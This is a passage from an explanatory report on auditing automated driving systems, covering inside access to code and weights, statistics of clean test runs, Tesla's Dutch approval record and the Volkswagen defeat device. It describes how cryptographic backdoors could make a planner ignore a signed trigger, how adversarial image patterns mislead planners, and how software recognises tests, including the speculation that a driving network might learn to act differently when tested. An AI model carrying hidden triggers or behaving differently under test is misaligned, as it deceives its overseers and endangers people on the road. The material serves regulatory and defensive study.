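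Saving computing time matters less to an authority than to a researcher. At an illustrative price of €2 an hour, the group's own 30-hour search would cost €60, and the 4,300 graphics-processor hours it estimated for a search without gradients would cost €8,600. Both amounts are small compared with the €365,000 that RDW charged Tesla for five months of work. The longer search would take less than four days on 50 processors.

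Gradients save far more work when the tester wants to change the camera image itself. Even the small images in one of the KING tests, 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, contain 196,608 values. *Off the Rails* assumes full access to the planner's weights and uses gradients to find image patterns that make the car drift off the road, disregard a collision risk or brake abruptly. A tester without the weights would have to search through that many values by trial and error, or hope that a pattern made for another planner also works. These tests are mainly relevant to security, because dirt or rain is unlikely to produce such a pattern by chance, but an attacker could print one and put it on a vehicle or beside the road.

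### Code and training data

Source code can help testers choose which scenarios to run, as Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *SafePlanner*. They read the planning code of Apollo, which sorts traffic into 14 kinds of situation, such as following a lane or waiting at a stop sign. They found 80 possible switches between these situations and built test scenarios around the 30 that their simulator supported. In 20,635 simulated runs, the car crashed, got stuck or failed its task 520 times. The team used Apollo's internal messages to help trace these failures to 15 causes, 14 of them previously unknown.

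In one case, the car never reached a destination on the other side of a wide road. Apollo allows a lane change only if the distance between the centres of the two lanes is less than half their combined width plus a margin of 0.3 metres. The map gave each lane a width of 3.5 metres, so the limit was 3.8 metres. The measured distance was 3.88 metres, so the software ruled out the lane change, without alerting the driver. A black-box tester could have found that the car fails on this road, but would be unlikely to have guessed that the cause was a difference of 8 centimetres, or that the same failure would occur wherever the map and the lanes differ by that much.

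Another fault left the car stuck at a stop sign. Apollo makes the car stop by placing a virtual wall in front of it, and removes the wall only while the software is in its stop-sign mode. If the car recalculated its route just after its front crossed the line, the software switched to ordinary lane following and the wall stayed. The team corrected four of the 15 causes, including both of these, and the failures disappeared without apparent side effects.

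Kim and colleagues also measured how much the code helped in finding faults, as opposed to explaining them. In nine hours, the full method found ten distinct faults, and random testing found four. The method found seven without the scenarios derived from the code, and also seven with those scenarios but without the guided search. A better black-box search may therefore help as much as access to the code, although these are small numbers from one piece of software.

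With the code, a tester can also see what the tests have missed. The tests reached 84 per cent of the relevant functions but only 63 per cent of the decisions within them. For instance, Apollo has a stage for creeping into a junction before a right turn, and a black-box tester would not know that this stage existed. The tests never triggered it because the car always moved off too fast.

An end-to-end network has no line of code that contains the 3.8-metre limit, so an inspector may learn more from its training data than from its code. Seyam and colleagues cite an estimate that safety-critical encounters make up less than 0.03 per cent of real driving time, which is under 18 minutes in 1,000 hours. They attribute the planners' failures to this shortage. In the cut-in example, an inspector could count the slow drifts in the training data and check whether the drivers in those recordings also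 braked late. This would help the authority judge whether more training is likely to fix the problem, though it would not prove the cause.

### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why rigorous audits of AI systems need more than black-box access. Their arguments are about AI systems in general, and some apply to driving better than others.

One argument for inside access is that testers without it have to guess which of the many possible inputs matter, and so tend to miss unusual failures. Testers of driving systems usually assume that a car that copes with a close cut-in will also cope with a more distant one. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that this is often wrong. Some systems failed in cases that were not among the most dangerous, and end-to-end systems did so much more often than modular ones. The four AI-based systems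 in the study had such failures in one or two types of scenario, at rates between 1.7 and 7.3 per cent. At 1.7 per cent, 24 random runs would miss the problem two times out of three. The argument for inside access is therefore strong for end-to-end systems. However, access to gradients is only a partial remedy, because gradients guide the search towards dangerous situations and these failures occur elsewhere.

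Another argument is that black-box testers cannot study components separately. Casper and colleagues give the example of filters that block an AI system's harmful outputs and so hide what the system would do without them. A car's emergency braking can hide a poor planner in the same way. An authority that accepts a backup as part of the safety case needs to know how often the car depends on it.

Casper and colleagues also warn that the choice of test inputs can bias the results, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system to pass them without fixing its underlying flaws. The cars that braked well on Euro NCAP's empty track but worse beside a few traffic cones show that standard tests can mislead, whether or not anyone intended it. These problems are a weaker reason for opening the stack, because testers can vary the scenarios and keep some secret without inside access.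 But those measures may fail against software that detects when it is being tested, as the diesel scandal showed.

Their last objection is that explanations based on black-box tests are often unreliable. In the Belgian speed-limit test, for example, at least three different faults could have produced the same behaviour. Inspecting the stack would probably show which fault was responsible if the software has a separate speed-limit function. It would help less with a network like DiffusionDrive, because none of its 92 million parameters has a specified meaning.

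*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes the best case for black-box tests, pointing out that they don't depend on how a system works inside and carry fewer of the risks of deeper access. An authority can put a modular car and an end-to-end car through the same cut-in test and compare them fairly. It can also retest after an update without learning how the new version works. A track test is better evidence than code of whether a car brakes in a particular situation. Authorities need deeper access mainly when they have to decide why a car failed, whether a repair will work elsewhere, or whether a backup is independent.

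### Backdoors that inspectors cannot find

Even full access may not reveal a backdoor planted by a dishonest developer, or by someone who trains the network for the developer. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a network misbehave when it receives a secret signal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, proves that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions.

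One kind of backdoor works in any machine learning model and defeats black-box testing. It uses a digital signature, a code that is easy to check but practically impossible to forge without a secret key. The altered model checks each input for a valid signature and behaves normally if it finds none. In a car, the signature might be hidden in a pattern on another vehicle, and the software would not brake for that vehicle. Testers without the key could run millions of scenarios and never produce a valid signature. An inspector who could read the software might notice the signature check, which is a good argument for white-box access.

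In the other construction, the attacker uses the prescribed training method and data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Even in a white-box inspection, an inspector with the architecture, the weights and the training data cannot tell the altered model from one trained without tampering. To rule this out, an authority would have to control how the random numbers were generated, or have someone it trusts repeat the training.

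The paper presents this result as a proof of concept for certain learning methods based on random features. It does not show that someone could hide such a backdoor in a modern driving network. It also has little bearing on ordinary faults, which nobody has hidden with cryptography. An authority can still learn a great deal about accidental weaknesses from the weights, but it should not treat a clean inspection as proof that the network has no backdoors or faults.

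### Secrets, theft, cost and skills

Makers have reasonable objections to opening their stacks. The weights and training methods may be worth billions, and an authority that held copies from every maker would be an obvious target for theft. A former inspector might also take a job with a competitor. Casper and colleagues outline technical, physical and legal safeguards, including "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the system, even one that uses gradients, but cannot copy its weights.

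Vehicle regulation already uses some arrangements of this kind, though mostly for documents and test results:

| Arrangement | What the authority gets | Use for vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection at the maker's premises | Confidential analyses, which stay with the maker | In use under UN Regulations 157 and 171 and the EU rules for driverless vehicles |
| Authority chooses scenarios and the maker runs them | Results of cases the maker did not choose | In use at Euro NCAP; EU rules let authorities require additional scenarios |
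| Compiled or encrypted stack for the authority's own simulator | Unlimited black-box runs | No approval is publicly known to have used it |
| Analysis of the weights without the right to copy them | Gradients and internal signals | No approval is publicly known to have used it |

On-site inspection protects documents well because nothing leaves the building. But inspectors have little time during a visit, and a simulator search may need hundreds of runs. Inspectors could start a search during a visit and return for the results, but the current rules do not describe a procedure for this.

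When the maker runs the authority's scenarios, the authority can repeat some of them on a track to check the results. It could also ask for a digital fingerprint of the software before revealing the scenarios, and compare it with that of the software in a car taken from a dealer. The comparison would reveal any later change to the software, but not how the software works.

An encrypted model would let the authority search without telling the maker which cases it was trying. The 2019 openpilot evaluation suggests this is technically possible, since the team ran neural networks it had only in compiled form. Adapting the software took a lot of work, and a production stack with its own chips and sensors would probably take more. Encryption does not remove the risk of theft, because the computer must decrypt the software to run it. A maker might therefore insist on supplying a sealed computer.

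Most of the cost of deeper access would be salaries. Two specialists working for six months at an illustrative €200 an hour would add about €384,000, roughly the amount of RDW's disputed bill. That is less than €10 for each of the nearly 40,000 cars that had Tesla's system in the Netherlands by June. A small maker with a few hundred shuttles would find it much harder to pay. This is a reason to reserve such reviews for systems that many people will use or that have already failed in ways the maker cannot explain.

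None of these arrangements makes up for a lack of expertise. The EU's list of what assessors must know does not include machine learning, and an inspector who has never trained a neural network will not know which analysis to ask for. National authorities could share a small team of specialists instead of each hiring their own.

Regulators could also draw more on carmakers' skills. Two of the five researchers who tested DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive worked at Mercedes-Benz, as did KING's lead researcher, so at least one carmaker has had people who can run such searches. An authority could order a maker to use gradients to search for scenarios that are dangerous for its own planner, hand over the most dangerous ones it finds, and let the authority drive a random selection on the track. The maker would not have to hand over the planner's weights, but the authority would still need someone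 who could judge whether the search was thorough.

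## How much safety does a passed test programme show?

A test that ends in a crash gives an authority something definite to act on. More often, the authority has a record with few or no failures and must decide how much safety it shows. That depends on how many runs the tester did and how it chose them.

### A thousand clean runs

Assume that a car has the same small probability p of failing in every run, and that one run does not affect the next. The car passes a single run with probability 1 − p, and n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Even a bad car can therefore pass by luck. A tester who accepts a 5 per cent risk of this looks for the failure rate at which

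(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a car completed 1,000 test runs without a failure, the tester could say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in less than about 0.3 per cent of such runs, or one in 333. A car with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95 per cent of 1,000-run programmes. The probability that the car is safe also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test, so it may not be 95 per cent.

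A failure rate of 0.3 per cent is high for driving, because someone who meets the tested situation once a day would see a failure about once a year. A car that fails on average once in 1,000 runs would still have a 37 per cent chance of completing a 1,000-run programme without a failure. Outsiders cannot apply the rule to RDW's thousand-odd runs with Tesla's system, because the number of failures is secret.

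The runs must also be independent. If a tester runs ten cut-in scenarios a hundred times each and the car reacts almost identically to every repeat of a scenario, the thousand runs show little more about cut-ins in general than ten would.

### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. American traffic had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 0.0000000109 per mile. Dividing 3 by p gives the distance a fleet must drive without a death to show that it is no worse than average, about 275 million miles (440 million kilometres). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If one death occurred, the fleet would have to drive about 435 million miles in total by the same method.

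Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a given limit. The random variation in a count of x deaths is roughly √x, so estimating the rate to within 20 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, requires (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the average rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which the hundred cars would need 400 years to drive.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot show that a car is safe enough in terms of deaths and injuries. But crashes and injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without either would be enough to set a useful upper limit on their rates.

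The EU's indicative limit for driverless vehicles is one death per ten million hours. By the 3 ÷ n rule, a maker would need 30 million hours without a death to show that its vehicles meet this limit. RDW's testing of Tesla's driver assistance system took a little over 3,000 hours.

### 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands

Customers drive much further than testers. If each of the 24 million kilometres that RDW reported in June without "any relevant incidents" counts as a run, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one relevant incident per 8 million kilometres.

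The best European figures available for comparison are for deaths. Live in the Future, a website citing official Dutch statistics, reports 675 road deaths in 2024 over roughly 140 billion vehicle-kilometres. For injuries and crashes, the American rates in Kalra and Paddock's report are a rough guide.

| Event | Average rate in traffic | Expected in 24 million km | Clean distance needed to show a rate no worse than average |
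|---|---|---|---|
| Death, Netherlands | One per 207 million km | 0.12 | 620 million km |
| Death, United States | One per 148 million km | 0.16 | 440 million km |
| Reported injury, United States | One per 2.1 million km | 11 | 6.3 million km |
| Reported crash, United States | One per 0.85 million km | 28 | 2.5 million km |

A car as dangerous as average Dutch traffic would have an 89 per cent chance of covering 24 million kilometres without a death. The Dutch record therefore provides almost no evidence about fatal crashes. It would be good evidence about injuries if RDW counted every injury as a relevant incident, but RDW has not defined the term. The comparison is also rough because the averages include lorries, motorcycles and old cars. Only 220 of the 675 people killed in Dutch traffic were in passenger cars, and some of the other deaths may not have involved a car at all.

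Tesla had recorded three collisions by then, which allows a comparison with manual driving. Tesla North (2026) published the company's figures up to 5 June, which Tesla summarised as 3.5 times fewer collisions than with manual driving. The last column shows how many collisions the system would have had at the rate for manual driving.

| Roads | With Tesla's system | Driven manually | Expected at the manual rate |
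|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0 in 16.6 million km | 33 in 158.7 million km | 3.5 |
| Other roads | 3 in 7.0 million km | 109 in 152.9 million km | 5.0 |

On other roads, a system no better than manual driving would have three or fewer collisions about 27 per cent of the time, so the difference there could easily be luck. The highway result is stronger evidence, because such a system would have no collisions there only 3 per cent of the time. Part of the claimed advantage comes from the mix of roads. Highways have fewer collisions per kilometre, and they made up 70 per cent of the distance driven with the system but 51 per cent of the manual distance. Adjusting for this reduces the factor of 3.5 to 2.8.

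In late November, RDW's Bernd van Nieuwenhoven told the Dutch news station BNR that the authority had not needed to intervene over any relevant incident since April. TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026) points out that this does not mean there were no incidents. RDW also gave no new distance figure, according to NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate a new limit.

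### The car and its driver together

All these figures describe Tesla's software and the supervising driver together. Suppose one version of the software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 kilometres, and drivers miss one in 1,000 of these mistakes. Another version makes one every 100,000 kilometres, but drivers trust it more and miss one in 100. Both produce one crash per 10 million kilometres. Without a driver, the first would crash ten times as often as the second.

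Tesla's *Article 39*, an online summary of the evidence for its European exemption, lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for the low collision rates. It calls judging the system only by its manoeuvres "a fundamental mischaracterization of its safety design". That is a fair point about a driver assistance system, but it also means that the record cannot support approval of the same software without a driver. To approve driverless use, an authority would need to know how often drivers took over and what would have happened otherwise. NodoZone notes that RDW has published no figures on takeovers.

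Drivers also choose when to switch the system on. If they drive manually in fog or near a confusing junction, the system drives the easier kilometres. Tesla acknowledges that its comparisons of customers' cars do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation.

### Chosen scenarios are not a random sample

A test programme can cover only a negligible share of possible traffic situations because there are so many. In a simulation in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), each of the eight cars around the tested one chose among 33 actions every tenth of a second. That gives 33⁸, or about 1.4 trillion, possible combinations each time.

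Under the 3 ÷ n rule, passing 1,000 random traffic situations puts the same limit on a car's average failure rate however many situations exist, just as an opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. This holds only if the tester draws the situations at random from the traffic the car will meet, so that common situations come up often and rare ones seldom.

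Almost no test programme samples scenarios in proportion to how often they occur on the road. Regulators choose scenarios that are important or easy to stage, and an adversarial search looks for the worst ones. The pass rate on such tests therefore cannot be converted into a failure rate on the road. The real failure rate may be much lower than the tests suggest if the chosen cases are harder than ordinary traffic, or higher if they omit a situation that the car handles badly.

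Tesla reports more than 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six European cities, with no safety-critical event. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the event rate at one per 77,000 tests, but it assumes that the tests are independent, and a car on a fixed route passes the same junctions repeatedly. The result also depends on what counts as safety-critical. Tesla gives a pass rate of 98.9 per cent for 6,974 roundabout tests, so the car failed about 77 of them, and none of those failures counted as a safety-critical event.

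Chosen scenarios are still better for finding rare faults, which random runs can easily miss.

### Testing the rare cases more often

Importance sampling combines deliberate choice with a valid estimate of the failure rate. The tester runs dangerous cases more often than they occur in traffic, then gives each result a weight that corrects for this:

weight = probability of the case in traffic ÷ probability of the case in the test

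In a made-up example, slow drifts are 1 per cent of all cut-ins, but the tester uses them for half of 1,000 runs.

| | Share of traffic | Share of test | Weight | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drifts | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 10 of 500 |
| Other cut-ins | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0 of 500 |

The estimated crash rate is (10 × 0.02 + 0 × 1.98) ÷ 1,000, or one crash in 5,000 cut-ins. A thousand random runs would have included only about ten slow drifts and probably no crash.

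The 500 clean runs in the second row show only that the failure rate for other cut-ins is below about 0.6 per cent, a limit 30 times the overall estimate. The low overall estimate is therefore convincing only if the tester has good reason to think that slow drifts are the main danger. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) calls the choice of test distribution the critical part of the method and describes one safeguard, which is to find the most likely scenario in each dangerous region and build the test around all of these scenarios.

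Feng and colleagues automated the selection by training the surrounding cars to drive normally most of the time and make a dangerous move at selected moments. They kept only the critical moments for training. On a simulated 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, the tested car crashed about once in 6.3 million ordinary runs and about once in 310 runs against the trained cars. After weighting to correct for the added dangerous moves, both methods gave the same crash rate. To estimate that rate to within 30 per cent, ordinary simulation needed 190 million runs and the new method needed 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. Across all their experiments, they report speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times.

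The method has also been used with a real car on two test tracks, with computer-generated traffic around it. At 24 runs an afternoon, however, 91,000 runs would take about 3,800 afternoons. An authority that wants this kind of estimate for a good system therefore still needs to run the driving stack in a simulator.

The speed-up also relies on realistic simulated traffic. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased because they match, on average, the results of simulated normal traffic, which the team built from recorded driving. If the simulated traffic is wrong, the estimate is wrong too. In the example above, if slow drifts are really 3 per cent of cut-ins, the crash rate is three times as high as calculated. Such mistakes are most likely for rare behaviour, because the recordings contain few examples of it. A poor training method can also distort the estimate. When the team tried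 a more common form of reinforcement learning, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate.

### Would a look inside narrow the uncertainty?

Reading the code or the weights adds no test runs, so it does not change the 3 ÷ n limit. But someone who knows how the driving software determines the car's actions can better guess which cases are dangerous, which makes importance sampling more reliable.

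An inspection can also change how confident the assessor is before considering the test results. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes a way to include such judgements without claiming too much. For example, the assessor might state 80 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 scenarios. The method then calculates the most cautious conclusion that fits this belief and the test results.

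A simplified example shows how much an inspection could add to test results. An assessor wants to know whether a car fails less than once in 1,000 runs. They think there is an 80 per cent chance that the failure rate is one in 10,000 and a 20 per cent chance that it is just above one in 1,000. After 1,000 clean runs, they can be 91 per cent sure that the car meets the standard. If an inspection had already raised their starting confidence to 95 per cent, the same runs would bring it to 98 per cent. Without the inspection, they would need about 1,700 more clean runs to reach 98 per cent.

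Justifying the 95 per cent is the hard part. An inspector of hand-written code may be able to confirm that one braking rule applies to every detected object, and so treat many scenarios as one, but an end-to-end network has no such rule to read. White-box access to these networks is currently more useful for finding faults than for showing that few remain. Still, if inspectors find a fault easily, that is a good reason to lower the starting confidence.

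### After an update

Evidence from the road applies most directly to the software version that was in use when it was collected. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in early November RDW approved changes Tesla had requested, including a cut in how far the system may exceed the speed limit, from 50 to 10 per cent. The 24 million kilometres were driven before this change. Driving more slowly should generally make crashes less severe, so the old record is probably still relevant, but other vehicles may cut in more often in front of a car that is slower than the traffic around it. Retraining the network would cast more doubt on the old record, because it could also change how the system drives in other situations.

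An assessor who adds the kilometres driven before an update to those driven after it assumes that the update made nothing worse, but discarding the earlier kilometres wastes useful evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate how much partial credit to give earlier testing. In their example, the software stays the same but the season changes. If an assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.

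*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reaches an even more cautious result for new software. In one of its cases, version A needs 69 million miles without a death to support a safety claim. The assessor is 80 per cent confident that version B, which replaces A, is safer. Even after A has driven those miles, B needs about 170 million of its own to support the same claim. B needs more because the assessor had some direct confidence in A's engineering, but for B has only the weaker belief that it is probably better than A. If the assessor were certain that B was safer, all of A's miles would count for B.

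Makers can strengthen the case that an updated version is as safe as the one tested by running both through the same recorded situations and examining every case where the new one does worse. An authority could ask for this comparison or run it on its own copies of the software. Under UN Regulation 156, however, the maker first judges whether an update affects the approval.

Frequent updates make it practically impossible to show a low death rate through road driving alone. EVwire reports that about 70,000 European owners were driving roughly a million kilometres a day with Tesla's system. At that pace, it would take about 20 months to cover the 620 million kilometres needed to show that the system matches the Dutch death rate. If Tesla changed the neural network every month, each version would cover only about 30 million kilometres.

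## Can a car pass by being tuned to the test?

A failure rate calculated from test runs applies to ordinary driving only if the car behaves the same way in both. A maker can cheat by installing software that recognises a test and changes the car's behaviour until the test is over. Even without cheating, a maker can produce a car that does better in tests than on the road by improving it mainly for the speeds and positions in the published protocol.

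In one Euro NCAP test, the car approaches a stationary motorcycle at 60 km/h. A car tuned to this test will also brake well for a stationary motorcycle on a real street at 60 km/h, but perhaps not at 67. If the software detects tests, the car may brake well at both speeds on the track and badly at both on the street. Testers can therefore expose tuning by changing the manoeuvre on the track, but to expose test detection they have to repeat the manoeuvre somewhere the software does not classify as a test.

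### Three diesel cars in California

The Volkswagen emissions scandal began with a comparison of this kind. Emissions are an exception to American self-certification, because a carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a model. The main test took place in a laboratory, where the car stood on rollers and followed a published speed profile for about 31 minutes.

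Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) measured exhaust on the road instead, in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned the work from West Virginia University. The council wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could emit little nitrogen oxide, according to CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions centre; it was not looking for cheating. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the project award at about $69,000.

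The team rented two cars, got a third from a private owner and checked all three for fault codes. They installed a portable exhaust analyser and drove each car on five routes: a motorway, city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, tested two of the cars in its laboratory. The limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

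| Car | In the laboratory | On the five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested | At or below the limit, except in the mountains (about 10 times) |

The Los Angeles city route is the most revealing, because the official laboratory test's speed profile comes from nearly the same streets. Traffic was slower than in that profile, but car A still emitted at least 15 times the limit. The engines also started warm, which should have lowered emissions compared with the laboratory test's cold start.

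The result depended on the route. The team also drove car B nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, and it averaged six times the limit. But it stayed below the limit on flat stretches with cruise control set to about 120 km/h, so a tester who had driven only those stretches would have passed it.

A large excess on the road was not proof of cheating either. Car C exceeded the limit about tenfold in the mountains, where the driving was unlike any of the official speed profiles. Thompson and colleagues suspected an innocent cause for part of car A's excess, because its emissions rose by 19 to 90 per cent while it was cleaning its soot filter, but that rise was far too small to explain a factor of 15. They confined their conclusions to the three cars, which they did not name. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later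 identified the two worst as Volkswagens.

### A year and a half of questions

When the study appeared, one Volkswagen manager wrote to a colleague, "It should first be decided whether we are honest," in an email quoted by Automotive Fleet. CARB and the EPA asked Volkswagen to explain the difference. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes how the regulators asked the company increasingly specific questions and tested cars themselves. Volkswagen employees replied with data and presentations that blamed innocent technical problems.

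Meanwhile, Volkswagen's engineers believed cars were spending too much time in test mode, which strained the exhaust system and caused parts to fail. In 2014 they made the cheating software better at telling a test from ordinary driving, and installed the new version in cars already on the road. The company told regulators the update would improve durability and emissions.

The EPA eventually withheld the certificate for Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models. On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen admitted to the regulators that its cars contained a "defeat device", the legal term for a design that weakens emission controls in normal driving without an accepted reason. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, about 482,000 cars were affected, and their emissions were up to 40 times the standard.

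The EPA already had a right to the information it needed. According to the plea agreement published by the U.S. Department of Justice, every application for a certificate had to describe and justify each element that adjusts the emission controls in response to speed, temperature or similar signals. Volkswagen concealed the one it used to cheat the test. The right to documents therefore failed for years, and began to work only when the regulators had measurements that contradicted the company's account and could withhold a certificate.

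After the admission, the regulators could find further cases from the cars' behaviour alone. CARB (2015) ran two models with larger engines, an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg, through test cycles different from the official ones and saw the same pattern. The total rose to about 590,000 cars. Including the civil settlements, Volkswagen's American penalties and other commitments came to about $20 billion, more than 100 times NHTSA's maximum fine for a related series of violations.

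### What the firmware contained

The EPA's notice to Volkswagen listed the signals that the software used to recognise a test. These included steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues worked out how the software combined these signals. They obtained the engine software from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops and from hobbyists who modify cars. They also used technical documents from hobbyist websites, written by Bosch, which made the engine computer.

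The software worked as follows:

1. When the engine starts, the software assumes that a test may be under way, provided that temperatures and air pressure are within very wide limits.
2. It tracks the time and the distance driven, and compares them with stored curves. Each pair of curves gives the shortest and longest distance that a car could have covered at each moment of a known test.
3. Once the car has strayed outside every pair of curves, the software concludes that it is on the road.
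4. It then switches to other engine settings, which can, for example, change how much exhaust gas the engine recirculates. Less recirculation means more nitrogen oxides but less soot in the filter.

In ten minutes, a car covers 5.7 kilometres at the official city test's average speed of 34 km/h and almost 17 on a motorway at 100 km/h, so the software could soon rule out that test. The company risked exposure only if the software mistook a test for an ordinary drive, because the opposite mistake just made the car run cleaner for a while.

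Some versions dated December 2014 also checked the steering, because a car on rollers doesn't need to steer. For the loosest curves, one pair of which matched ten official tests, the software ruled out a test if the driver turned the steering wheel more than 20 degrees for over a second. CARB was already investigating Volkswagen when these versions appeared.

Contag and colleagues then wrote a program to search for the same logic in other versions. It analysed 924 copies of the software, typically in under two minutes each, and flagged 406. Road measurements could show that a car broke the limit, but the code showed the exact trigger, how it had changed over eight years and which engine functions it affected. The researchers also found strong evidence that Bosch had written the code and Volkswagen had switched it on, which raised the question of who else was responsible.

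Even so, an inspector with the same material might have missed it before the scandal. Bosch's documents call the function a "customer-specific acoustic condition", which sounds like a way to reduce engine noise. One of them is 8,771 pages long, and the diagram is on page 3,102. Contag and colleagues knew that Volkswagen had cheated and could build on other researchers' work, so their success does not show that a routine inspection would have found the device.

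Their program also finds only one kind of cheat. By reading the code themselves, they found a simpler one in the Fiat 500X, which cleaned its nitrogen oxide trap less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds. The European laboratory test took less than 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars could detect a laboratory test, and a timer works without detecting one. In the early 1990s, General Motors sold Cadillacs that used a richer fuel mixture and emitted too much carbon monoxide when the air conditioning was on, but laboratories tested them with it off. A tester who thought to run a longer test or turn on the air conditioning could have caught these cheats without seeing any code.

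### Is driver assistance tuned to rating tests?

Euro NCAP believes that some test performance comes from tuning to the test. Palao and colleagues, who describe the research behind its new tests, conclude that makers can optimise a system for a narrow set of conditions without making it equally reliable outside them. Smy reports in *Euro NCAP to stop automakers ‘gaming’ crash tests with real-world testing* that Michiel van Ratingen, Euro NCAP's secretary general, called this a constant temptation in the industry. He thinks engineers who are paid to deliver a five-star rating will optimise for it.

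This is good evidence that makers have an incentive to tune their cars to the test, but it doesn't show how many do. The most relevant measurements are of Euro NCAP's four research cars, some of which did far worse after small changes such as added traffic cones. Tuning would produce this result, but so would training the software on too few cluttered streets.

A tester could distinguish between the two explanations by looking for a car that does better at a published test speed than at easier speeds nearby. The old test with a braking car ahead used only one combination of speeds. If a car avoided the crash at that combination but hit the target when both cars drove slightly slower, the difficulty of the task could hardly explain the difference. Palao and colleagues report no such comparison.

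No driving software is publicly known to deliberately recognise a safety test. This is only weak evidence that none does, because Euro NCAP judges behaviour alone and approval authorities do not routinely inspect the code. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States from 2008 to 2015 before it admitted that their software detected emissions tests.

Safety tests would also be easier to recognise than emissions tests. Volkswagen's engine computer had to detect the test rollers indirectly, from time, distance and steering, but an automated driving system has cameras and usually satellite positioning. It could detect the standard test dummy or the empty track, or compare the car's position with a list of test sites.

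A carmaker would have less motive to tune a car to a driving test than Volkswagen had to cheat on emissions tests, but it would have some. Volkswagen had a lot to gain from turning its emission controls down. The soot filter had to last 120,000 miles but would have lasted only 50,000 under normal load, according to a New York State legal complaint cited by Contag and colleagues. A car that brakes very readily annoys its owner with false alarms, so a dishonest maker could use a sensitive setting on the track and a less sensitive one for customers. But people would die on the road as a result, and crash investigators would have the recordings.

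An end-to-end network might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. If engineers train it on many recordings from test tracks, it may learn to brake early for dummies on empty asphalt and later for real pedestrians. The test results would then overstate how safe the car is, even though investigators would find no "acoustic condition" in the code and no lie to prosecute.

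### Testing anywhere in a range

Despite Euro NCAP's random selection and robustness layers, a maker still knows every case in the grid. From 2029, Euro NCAP aims to let makers declare the ranges of speeds, points of impact and angles in which a system works. It will then test anywhere within those ranges. "We will basically test whatever we think is interesting to test," van Ratingen said. Euro NCAP could also add changes in light or weather.

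Picking test speeds at random from the whole range should work well against tuning to individual test points. Suppose a maker has tuned a car to eight speeds, from 10 to 80 km/h in steps of ten, and the car performs as declared only within 1 km/h of each. These bands cover 14 of the 70 km/h in the range, or a fifth. If Euro NCAP picks three speeds at random from those eight, the car passes every time. If it picks them from the whole range, the chance that all three fall within the bands is less than 1 per cent.

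It would do less about software that recognises the standard dummy better than a real person, because the dummy looks the same at every speed. The programme relies on makers' own data for changes in what the sensors detect. Palao and colleagues concede that it is not fully independent in this respect, and describe the arrangement as transitional. They expect future assessments to give robustness more weight in the score and to make more use of simulation. More simulation will not make the programme more independent if makers continue to run the simulations themselves.

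Testing at any point in a range would not expose software designed to detect when it is on a test track, because it can use its best setting at 67 km/h as easily as at 60 km/h.

Euro NCAP's road driving is a better check on tuning to the test. In 2029 it will expand from speed limits to other driver assistance functions, with test drivers covering long distances in varied conditions. This could expose a car that keeps to its lane or the speed limit only on a track. It cannot expose a car tuned to pass emergency braking tests, because testers cannot send a pedestrian in front of a car in traffic. To check emergency braking, a laboratory could close an ordinary street for an afternoon and use a dummy that looks different from the standard one.

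### Random tests, anonymous cars and software checks

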